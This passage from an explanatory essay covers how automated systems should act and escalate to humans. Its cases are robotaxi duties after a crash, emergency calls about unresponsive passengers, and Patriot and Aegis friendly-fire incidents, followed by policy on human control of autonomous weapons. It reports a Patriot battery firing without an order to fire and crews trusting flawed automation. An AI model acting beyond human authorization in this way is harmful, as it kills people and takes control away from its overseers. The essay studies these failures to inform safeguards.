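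Several US states have rewritten the duties with this in mind:

- North Carolina's 2017 law treats them as met if the car or its operator promptly contacts the police and calls for medical help where appropriate. In a serious enough crash, the car must also stay until the people affected have its registration and insurance details and an officer allows its removal.
- Florida's 2019 law lifts the duty to give information and aid if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police. It also lifts the duty if the car is merely capable of alerting them.
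- Texas's 2017 law simply required the vehicle, or any human operator, to comply with the ordinary duties after a crash.

North Carolina's version is the clearest decision rule because it specifies whom to contact and what the car does meanwhile. Florida's second condition is weak, since the ability to send an alert doesn't help anyone unless the car sends it. The Texas wording keeps every duty in place, including the duty to give aid, but gives engineers little guidance on how an empty car should do that.

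None of these rules expressly requires anyone to look under the car. Lawmakers had little need to require this of human drivers, who can feel a bump and get out to check. According to Exponent's report, an alert driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. For a driverless car, someone has to specify that step explicitly. Koopman proposes that the car should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous.

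### The cat under the car

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping for passengers. Surveillance footage later published by the New York Times shows a woman crouching beside the stationary car, apparently trying to coax the cat out, before the car drove off.

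The woman had the information the car needed but no quick way to communicate it. A human driver would probably have seen her crouching and waited, or wound down the window. The car could have followed a rule to stay still and have a remote worker look whenever someone bends down right beside it. This rule would cause some false alarms, because people also crouch to tie their shoes, but each would hold the car at the kerb for only a few seconds.

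Animals are a harder case than people partly because the car may not detect that it has hit one, in which case it won't apply its rule for what to do after a collision. Running over a cat may register on its sensors much like crossing a pothole. Making the detection more sensitive would send remote workers many questions about potholes. A car could reduce these by asking only when its sensors had detected something alive nearby shortly before the bump.

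The law also gives designers less guidance about animals. California treats an owned pet as property, so a driver who hits one generally has the same duties as after damaging a parked car or a fence. The driver must stop and either tell the owner or leave a note and notify the police. The law also requires stopping where the car won't impede traffic. That makes sense after hitting a fence, but if a dog is under the wheels, pulling over first can cause it the same injuries it would cause a person. A stray or wild animal has no owner to notify.

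In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop after injuring a horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The driver must also report the accident to the police within 24 hours unless they have given their details to someone with reasonable grounds for asking. The list mostly follows the value of farm and working animals. It doesn't include cats or deer, so a driver who ran over KitKat, a cat, in London would have had no duty under this section to stop for him.

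A driverless car could follow these lists exactly and still leave a cat to die slowly in the road. Its designers would do better to choose the recipient by who can help:

| What the car has hit | Whom to tell first | What the car does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An ambulance dispatcher, then the police | Stays still until someone has located everyone involved |
| A pet or farm animal | The local animal rescue or control service, and the police where the law requires it | Stays still until someone has checked underneath |
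| A deer or other large wild animal | The police or road authority, because the body may cause another crash | Pulls over with its hazard lights on, once nothing is underneath |
| Something it cannot identify | A remote worker | Stays still until the worker has looked |

The table doesn't list the owner because the car seldom knows who that is. An animal service can read a microchip, and the shop's staff could have told a remote worker about KitKat if asked through the speaker. Calling 911 for every injured cat would be a mistake, because dispatchers need their lines for people.

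### What a road authority could do with the report

Police and ambulance services use a report to respond to one crash. The road authority, which designs and maintains the street, can use the same facts to prevent others. It can remove a dead deer within the hour, and it can put up a fence or a warning sign if it keeps getting reports of deer on the same stretch of road.

The Santa Monica crash is a good example, because it happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rises to 25 mph. According to the preliminary police account, the child crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. NHTSA can make Waymo change how its cars drive near schools. The city can move the queue of parents' cars and extend the slower zone down the street, which NHTSA can't do.

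One crash is weak evidence for redesigning a street, but a robotaxi fleet also records each time its cars brake hard for a child and how often they pass without incident, which police crash records don't show. Suppose the cars brake hard for a pedestrian eight times in every 2,000 passes on one street and once in every 2,000 on similar streets nearby. The city could investigate the first street before anyone is hurt. It would need only places, times and counts, not video of the children.

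A collision report can currently fail to reach the authority that could use it. California's DMV has a form on which companies describe how a driverless car's collision happened, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars under a testing permit. The car that dragged the woman had a permit for regular service, so Cruise sent the DMV only a form with the insurance details.

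## Passengers who do not respond: when to call emergency services

Unlike after a collision, a robotaxi company can't be sure that anything has happened when a passenger stays in the car at the end of a ride and doesn't answer. The passenger is probably asleep, but may be having a stroke. This happens so often in Austin that police and firefighters call these passengers "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander in the city's emergency medical service, counted 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, the Los Angeles Times reports. Only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital.

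Waymo had more than 100 cars in Austin in July 2025, according to a City of Austin presentation, so this was roughly one call per car over nine months, or one every three days across the city. San Francisco may have more. *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, in Transport Topics, reports 250 incidents there in 2025, but that figure comes from Austin officials speaking at a public meeting. San Francisco officials would not give reporters a number, and the companies don't publish theirs.

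### Speak, look, call

A remote worker first speaks to a silent passenger through the car's speakers and looks at him through the interior cameras. If the passenger still doesn't respond, company protocols often require the worker to call 911. The OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026), an AI-written summary, wrongly attributes these calls to "AI systems". A person places each call after hearing no answer, so the worker needs better information or a better rule, and making the software less sensitive would not necessarily reduce the number of calls.

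Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan of January 2026 contains its rules for passengers in trouble. The company filed the plan with California's regulator as part of *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Waymo's Rider Support team talks to passengers.

| Situation | Who gets the alert | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger falls ill | Rider Support, which calls 911 if the passenger needs emergency services | The plan has no fixed rule |
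| A passenger may be committing a crime | Rider Support, which ends the trip and calls 911 | Pulls over at a safe place |
| Someone tampers with the car's outside sensors | Rider Support, which may end the trip and report the passenger to the police | Stops until it is safe to go on |

Passengers can call for help through the car's screen or the app, and Rider Support typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. A passenger who has fainted can't do this, and the plan's sections on rider support and emergencies don't specify how long the worker should keep trying to reach a passenger who doesn't respond before calling 911, or where the car should wait.

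How long the worker should wait before calling emergency services depends on whether the passenger is visibly breathing. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation or a defibrillator. A worker who can't see the passenger breathing should therefore call at once and keep talking through the speakers until help arrives. If the passenger is clearly breathing, the worker can spend several minutes trying to wake him first.

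Passengers who can answer are much easier to help. On 8 December 2025, a woman in labour was riding in a Waymo to a San Francisco hospital. Rider Support "detected the unusual activity", called her and contacted 911, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Baby born in a Waymo in San Francisco, autonomous vehicle company says*. The car kept driving to the hospital (6abc, *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital*, 2025) and got there before the emergency services (Transport Topics, *Woman Has Baby in Waymo Self-Driving Taxi in San Francisco*).

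Driving on was a good default because she was already on her way to a hospital and could say what was happening. It would be a worse default for a passenger whose heart may have stopped, since nobody in a moving car can resuscitate him and an ambulance crew would have to chase the car. The car should stop where the crew can find it.

### How likely an emergency has to be

The cost rule for software assistants has a simple version for emergency calls. Let $p$ be the probability that the passenger really needs help, $B$ the benefit of a timely call if he does, and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. On average, a call gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)C$, so it is worth making when $pB > (1-p)C$, which means when

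$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If $p$ is 0.03, as the Austin transports suggest, a call pays only if $B$ is more than $0.97/0.03$, or about 32, times $C$.

Many false alarms are acceptable because saving a life is worth far more than an hour of a crew's time. Suppose that a false alarm costs a city $1,000 and that a timely call raises the chance of survival in a real emergency by only one percentage point. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so the benefit of a timely call, $B$, would be about $130,000. Calling is then worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above about 0.8%, so calling at 3% is easily justified, even though 97 calls in 100 are false alarms.

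The result changes if false alarms hurt other patients. Suppose one false alarm in 2,000 leads to a death elsewhere because the nearest crew is busy with a sleeping passenger. This adds $6,500 to $C$ and raises the threshold to about 5.5%, so the average Austin call would do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and a city would have to measure the real ones. A false alarm at four in the morning, when three ambulances are idle, does much less harm than one on a Saturday night when all of them are out.

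The benefit also depends on how quickly the crew can reach the passenger. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants all robotaxi companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car and opening its doors. His firefighters have about four minutes on the way to a call, which he considers too little time to find out which company's car it is and how it works.

### Why 3% is the wrong number for the next passenger

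A worker deciding whether to call 911 should use the probability that the passenger on the screen needs help, because the average across all calls can be badly misleading. Suppose that 90 of every 100 calls are about passengers who are visibly breathing, of whom 0.5% need help, and ten are about passengers whose breathing the worker can't make out, of whom 25% need help. The average risk is about 3%, which is much too high for the first group and much too low for the second. If the threshold for calling 911 is 0.8%, the worker should call for the ten and not for the 90.

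A passenger who is breathing may still be in danger. SFist (2026), summarizing a CNN investigation, reports that responders have sometimes found intoxicated riders asleep in the back seat. A drunk passenger can breathe normally and then choke on his own vomit, so his posture and any later change in his condition matter too. A worker who decides not to call emergency services should keep checking on him.

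The Austin figure is also based on very few cases. If about 3% of the 99 calls ended in transport, that is three people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 9%. For the average call to be worthwhile, $B$ would have to be at least 11 times $C$ at the highest rate in that range and at least 160 times $C$ at the lowest.

Transport to hospital is an imperfect measure of need. A paramedic can give sugar to a diabetic passenger or reverse an opioid overdose, and the passenger may then refuse to go to hospital. That passenger needed the call but isn't counted in the 3%. Conversely, a crew may take a drunk man to hospital mainly because it has nowhere else safe to leave him. Patterson told the city council that most sleepers need no further medical treatment, which suggests that the true share is low. A record of what the crew found and did at the car would be a better measure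 of need.

Waymo says it has cut emergency calls about passengers by more than half, according to PureSource News, a news digest. If its workers have become better at recognising ordinary sleep, a larger share of the remaining calls should be real emergencies. But if they are just waiting longer or calling less often about everyone, that share may not change, and some passengers may get help too late.

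### Automatic calls from cars and phones

Other systems call for help without going through a worker. Since 31 March 2018, the European Union has required new models of car and light van to have *eCall*, which dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash. The sensors that fire the airbags usually trigger it. It sends the car's location and direction of travel, then opens a voice connection so that the operator can ask whether anyone is hurt. Airbags seldom fire without a crash, so an automatic eCall is based on much better evidence of an emergency than a passenger's silence. People in the car can also start an eCall with a button, which produces more false alarms because some press it by mistake or to get a breakdown truck.

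A phone has weaker evidence because it infers a crash from motion, noise and changes in air pressure. Apple's Crash Detection, introduced for its phones and watches in 2022, sounds an alarm after an apparent crash and calls the emergency services after 20 seconds unless the user cancels.

That winter, skiers' devices called emergency services about car crashes that hadn't happened. The fire department in Kita-Alps Nagano, Japan, said that 134 of the 919 emergency calls it received between mid-December and 23 January were false alarms, mostly from iPhones. The 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, which covers several ski resorts, received 185 automatic crash calls in about ten days, and its director told the New York Times that managing them took up her whole day. Apple later adjusted the software. The countdown often failed to prevent false alarms, probably because people in thick clothes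 and helmets didn't notice a phone in a pocket. We can't tell from these counts how many false alarms the countdown stopped, because they include only calls that nobody cancelled.

A countdown works by making silence more informative. If injured users never cancel and a share $r$ of uninjured users do, the probability of a real emergency after the countdown runs out is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

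Suppose $p$ is 3% when the alarm starts. If 90% of uninjured users cancel, $p$ rises to 24% by the end of the alarm, and a call is much easier to justify. If only 20% cancel, as might happen on a ski slope, $p$ rises to just under 4%. The delay does fairly little harm in both cases, since someone in cardiac arrest loses about 3% of his chance of survival in 20 seconds.

This method works poorly for sleeping passengers because they are as silent as unconscious ones. The worker's voice through the speakers already acts as a countdown, but it fails to wake the deepest sleepers. Raising $r$ means waking more of them. Ditto Kasendar, the designer whom Los Angeles firefighters woke, remembers soft music playing in the car on his ride home. At the end of a ride, the car could turn off the music, switch on the cabin lights and sound an alarm that gets louder, with an "I'm OK" button on the screen.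 Most people who had only nodded off would then wake before anyone had to call 911, though a very drunk passenger might sleep through all of it.

### Who pays for the false alarms

The city bears most of $C$, but the company decides when to call. For the company, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a worker's time, while a dead passenger whom nobody reported could lead to a lawsuit and national news coverage. Its own threshold is therefore close to zero, and it has good reason to tell its workers to call whenever they are unsure. Bryant Walker Smith means this when he argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated driving.

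The passenger doesn't pay for an unnecessary visit from the fire service either, although Waymo charges $50 for a spill the passenger reports and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. Kasendar paid only his $8 fare after falling asleep, and the response made him more likely to use Waymo. Charging people who fall asleep would be a mistake because many are on their way home from a party, and some might drive themselves if taking a robotaxi could leave them with an ambulance bill.

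A better solution would be for the city to charge the company. Many American cities already fine people for repeated false burglar alarms. A fee equal to $C$ for each false alarm would make the company bear the cost that it now passes on. But the fee might also discourage calls that could save someone, because $B$ goes mainly to the passenger rather than the company. A city could reduce this risk by leaving the first calls each month free and charging only above a set rate per thousand rides. It could also waive the fee when the worker has described the passenger's breathing and position to the dispatcher.

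Austin could have trouble introducing such a fee on its own. The Austin Chronicle reports that a 2017 Texas law gives the state authority over automated vehicles and prohibits cities from making their own rules. When Patterson and other officials described their experience to two city committees in April 2026, Waymo did not send anyone. The state, which now licenses driverless fleets, could require operators to pay for false alarms as a condition of the licence.

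The fee would also have to reflect the call itself, because a dispatcher handling a call about a sleeping passenger can't answer someone else. Discussing the calls that stalled Waymos caused during the December 2025 blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, warned that a high volume of calls can delay help for people in "true life-and-death situations" (Jalopnik, *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*).

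### What else the camera sees

Austin's dispatchers assume a possible heart attack when the worker can't see the passenger breathing, so a clear camera view of the passenger's chest can spare the city a full emergency response. But the same camera also records people who are ill, drunk, kissing or in tears. According to its safety plan, Waymo may use its interior cameras to help in an emergency, find lost items, check that cars are clean, enforce its rules and improve its products. Its privacy policy allows it to keep some information for investigations and safety.

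In July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were drinking in a Waymo and firing a toy gun that shoots soft, water-filled pellets. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) reports that remote monitors saw them, called 911 and had the car pull over. This follows the rule in Waymo's plan for a crime that a worker sees happening. Such a case is easier than one in which a passenger only talks about committing a crime.

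In Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), police say they received a call about a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle. They therefore carried out a high-risk traffic stop, then released the teenagers to their parents. A worker who sees someone firing what looks like a gun out of a car window should call the police. But a mistaken call here can do much more harm than wasting an ambulance crew's hour, because armed officers may approach a child who is holding a toy. The worker should tell the dispatcher what the cameras show and what remains unclear, including whether the gun could be a toy.

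The police also said that the teenagers had been free to leave the car. Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that the authorities and Waymo tricked them into staying by pretending that the car was having problems. That may have prevented a chase, but a passenger who has read about it may not believe a remote worker who tells them to stay in a car that really has broken down.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and thinks some supervision makes sense. But Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, says that a car with nobody else in it feels private to passengers. Both have a point, since a driver sees as much as a camera does, but he doesn't usually keep a recording, and passengers don't forget that he is there.

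Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, argues that companies don't have to monitor people at all, because privacy-preserving technology exists. Radar is one option for sleeping passengers. Volvo's EX90 has interior radar that can detect the tiny movements of a sleeping child, so that nobody locks one in by accident. A similar sensor in a robotaxi could show the worker whether a passenger is breathing, and how fast, without producing a picture of him. A camera could then stay off until the passenger failed to respond. Radar wouldn't identify every emergency, because someone having a stroke may breathe normally, but it would let the worker answer the question Austin's dispatchers care about most, which is whether the passenger is breathing.

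### Sending an attendant first

SFCTA reports that Waymo and San Francisco officials agree that they rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles. Waymo's roadside staff also retrieve these vehicles. When a passenger won't wake up, they could knock on the window and shake him, which a remote worker can't do.

An attendant is cheaper than an ambulance but slower to help, since he has to reach the car and may then have to call 911 anyway. In the earlier example, a false alarm costs $1,000 and a timely call in a real emergency is worth $130,000. If sending an attendant costs $100 and the delay halves the benefit of the call, sending him first has an expected cost of $100 + 65{,}000\,p$ dollars, compared with $1{,}000\,(1-p)$ for calling 911 at once and $130{,}000\,p$ for doing nothing. The attendant is the best choice when $p$ is between about 0.15% and 1.4%.

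This range includes the 90 visibly breathing passengers in the earlier example, each with a 0.5% chance of needing help, but not the ten whose breathing the worker can't see. The worker should still call 911 immediately for those ten. While the attendant is on his way, the car should wait at the kerb with the cabin lights on, and the worker should keep watching and call an ambulance if the passenger's breathing changes. The company would pay for the visit, so it would also have a reason to install a louder alarm.

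## Air defence weapons: firing by default or on a human's order

Firing an air defence weapon at a friendly aircraft by mistake can kill everyone aboard, and holding fire against a real missile can kill the people the weapon protects. The crew has minutes at most to decide. Designers can let the computer fire unless a human stops it, or make it wait for a human's order. Weapons set up each way have killed people by mistake.

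### Two ways to fire a Patriot

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each object on the radar by how it flies and show the result to the crew as an icon. Patriot also uses *IFF* ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode, where a human must order the launch, and "on the loop" in automatic mode, where the system launches unless somebody stops it.

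The automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive fast and may arrive in large numbers. Failing to fire can also kill people. In 1991 a software problem prevented a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a government audit quoted by The Register (2004).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

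### One minute over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The screen of a nearby Patriot battery showed it as an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

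The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had complied with the rules of engagement. Several safeguards had failed before that minute began:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them |
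| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| The crew's judgement | The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |

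A human launched this missile, but had almost nothing to judge by except the computer's classification. An icon for an anti-radiation missile doesn't show whether the computer is 30% or 99% sure. Suppose that a real missile would kill four soldiers and a mistaken launch would kill two airmen. Under the rule for emergency calls, firing is justified only if the probability of a real missile is above one third, so 30% would not be enough.

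Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could not know this, and if the missile had been real, the delay might have killed them. Another possible default was to switch off the radar that such a missile follows, although some modern missiles can store the location of the transmitter.

### A launch that nobody ordered

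On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired without an order to fire.

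If Scharre's account is right, the commander in effect authorized the launch by taking a step that sounded like preparation. A person on the loop can stop a machine only if they know what it will do next.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. It warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to this war.

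The war involved about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 200 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce about one false alarm for every 2,000 real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would almost always be right in the second war, but in the first would risk shooting down about four friendly aircraft.

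The actual record was close to this example. The two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that a U.S. Army Research Laboratory study calls unacceptable. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the only target taken for an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The crew in Kuwait already had the power to hold fire, so authority without these additions would not be enough. Many operators had also lost skills they would need. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for tracking other aircraft atrophy. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of decline among people who supervise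 automation.

### The airliner that was climbing

USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had the opposite problem. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Aegis can fire automatically, but that day the decision to fire belonged to the captain, Will Rogers. He ordered two missiles launched, and they killed all 290 people on board.

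The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew had reported with the data Aegis had recorded:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters |

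An operator had probably left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The display contributed to the altitude error. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as digits on a small separate readout. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember one number and compare it with the next while the ship was in a gun battle.

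Fogarty's investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack, and once somebody called the aircraft an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that identification. Psychologists call this *scenario fulfilment*.

Rogers had a little under four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he let the aircraft come closer while his crew broadcast warnings. Most of these went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Rogers also told his superior that he intended to fire. The superior agreed, but he had only the Vincennes's description of the situation. A second person's approval adds little protection if it is based on the first person's mistake. Captain David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat.

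In Kuwait the crew accepted the computer's wrong classification, an error often attributed to automation bias, whereas in the Gulf the crew misread correct data from the computer. Moving the final decision from the crew to the computer, or the reverse, would therefore address only one of these failures. A better safeguard would compare the crew's judgement with the computer's data. Aegis had the altitude data to warn the crew that the aircraft they called descending was climbing, and it could have displayed the trend with an arrow. In Kuwait an independent source, such as a headquarters with a list of returning aircraft, might have contradicted the computer's classification.

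### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats often demand *meaningful human control* over weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

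The tracking condition applies to the people and equipment together, so giving the crew a button is not enough to meet it. The Patriot battery's commanders had a strong reason not to shoot down friendly aircraft. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to its base, which should have kept the battery from firing. But neither the software nor the crew could use that fact, so the people and equipment together failed the condition.

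It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The crew gave the order without knowing how broad the software's criteria were. The engineers who had set the criteria were not in Kuwait, and the pilots didn't know that their IFF had failed. When understanding is divided among people in this way, the nearest operator can easily become a moral crumple zone. But exercises had already shown that encrypted IFF was unreliable, and somebody chose to operate a battery before its communications equipment had arrived. A senior commander who knew both facts, or should have known them, could perhaps satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition.

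The Vincennes did better on tracing, because Rogers was trained, present and in command, but it failed on tracking, because the ship did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was an airliner. Meaningful human control can therefore be missing even when a human makes every decision.

### Why a human should decide

One argument for letting only humans decide to kill is based on dignity. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should not die by the decision of a machine that cannot grasp the value of a life. A human can at least recognise the target as a person and decide to show mercy. Critics reply that an artillery shell cannot grasp the value of a life either, and that a soldier may kill out of hatred.

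No experiment can settle whether Heyns is right, and opinion surveys show only that many people share his unease. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, about six in ten respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. His argument applies more clearly to a drone that targets soldiers than to a Patriot aimed at a missile, which carries no one. Yet a rule against targeting people would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the software had not classified their aircraft as crewed.

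The argument from responsibility concerns who can be blamed after a weapon fires. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon makes its own choices, it may be unfair to blame its programmers or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. An obvious reply is that a commander who sends out a weapon with unpredictable effects is responsible for taking that risk.

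The two disasters only partly support Sparrow. After the Tornado, it was hard to find one person who had understood the danger. Having a human decide makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but institutions must still choose to do so, and there was little accountability in the Gulf. The US Navy did not court-martial Rogers, and he later received a medal for his service as the ship's captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

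The legal argument starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that would be disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Whether a given number of civilian deaths would be excessive depends on context and values, and no sensor can measure it. Patriot's broad criteria are good evidence that rules written too generally can fit a particular war badly, but they don't prove that a machine could never make these legal judgements well.

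### Arkin's reply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified. It has no fear or anger, and it could report violations by the soldiers around it. He also suggests that a robot could avoid scenario fulfilment, and cites the Vincennes as an example of its consequences.

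Arkin proposes an *ethical governor*, a component between the robot's decision and its weapon. It checks each proposed attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and automatically blocks any attack that breaks one.

Arkin's evidence about humans is strong. In a US Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. His evidence about machines is much weaker, because he demonstrated the governor in simulations, where the designer supplies the facts it needs. An ethical governor in the Patriot battery would have approved the launch given the same false classification, because firing on an incoming missile is lawful self-defence. Arkin accepts that the technology is not ready and has supported a moratorium until it meets a high standard.

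His comparison is still a useful test. If a machine attacked civilians less often than trained soldiers did in the same conditions, anyone insisting on human decisions would have to explain why the extra deaths were acceptable. People who object on grounds of dignity could accept those deaths more easily than people who rely on the legal argument. No public trial has made this comparison in combat, and one would be difficult to conduct because investigators seldom learn who every victim was.

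### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, relates the Pentagon's categories to a human's place in the loop:

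- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, which puts the human in the loop.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while a human can stop it, which puts the human on the loop.
- Other autonomous weapons select and engage targets with no further human intervention after activation.

A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if it makes its final approach without human control. In the war in Ukraine, for example, many drones have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

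The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a human in the loop, or set a minimum time for the human's decision. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the directive. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that suits every situation. This flexibility makes sense, since a crew facing a volley of missiles can't consider each one as carefully as a commander can consider a planned attack on a building. But it also makes the requirement hard to enforce, because someone could call nearly any arrangement appropriate.

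The directive also requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get operator input before continuing. Supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review if they defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and don't target humans. Patriot and Aegis have similar defensive roles.

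In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't specify whether the phrase about human judgement should stay. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary in a letter against a hasty revision that would shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text had appeared by the end of the month.

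Another Pentagon document has already moved towards putting humans on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine discusses this in a chapter about the future, which does not change the directive. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

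Congress may put the existing phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported on 17 November 2026 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

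The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the convention's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a future instrument but does not decide whether it would be binding.

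Reaching that consensus meant weakening the text. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* summarizes a Washington Post report that, on the last day, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and a provision that a human check AI-selected targets before a strike. The newspaper relied on documents and people familiar with the closed talks, and the governments concerned did not answer its questions. Even if the provision had stayed, a check like the one in Kuwait might have satisfied it, unless the text also specified how much time and information the human needs.

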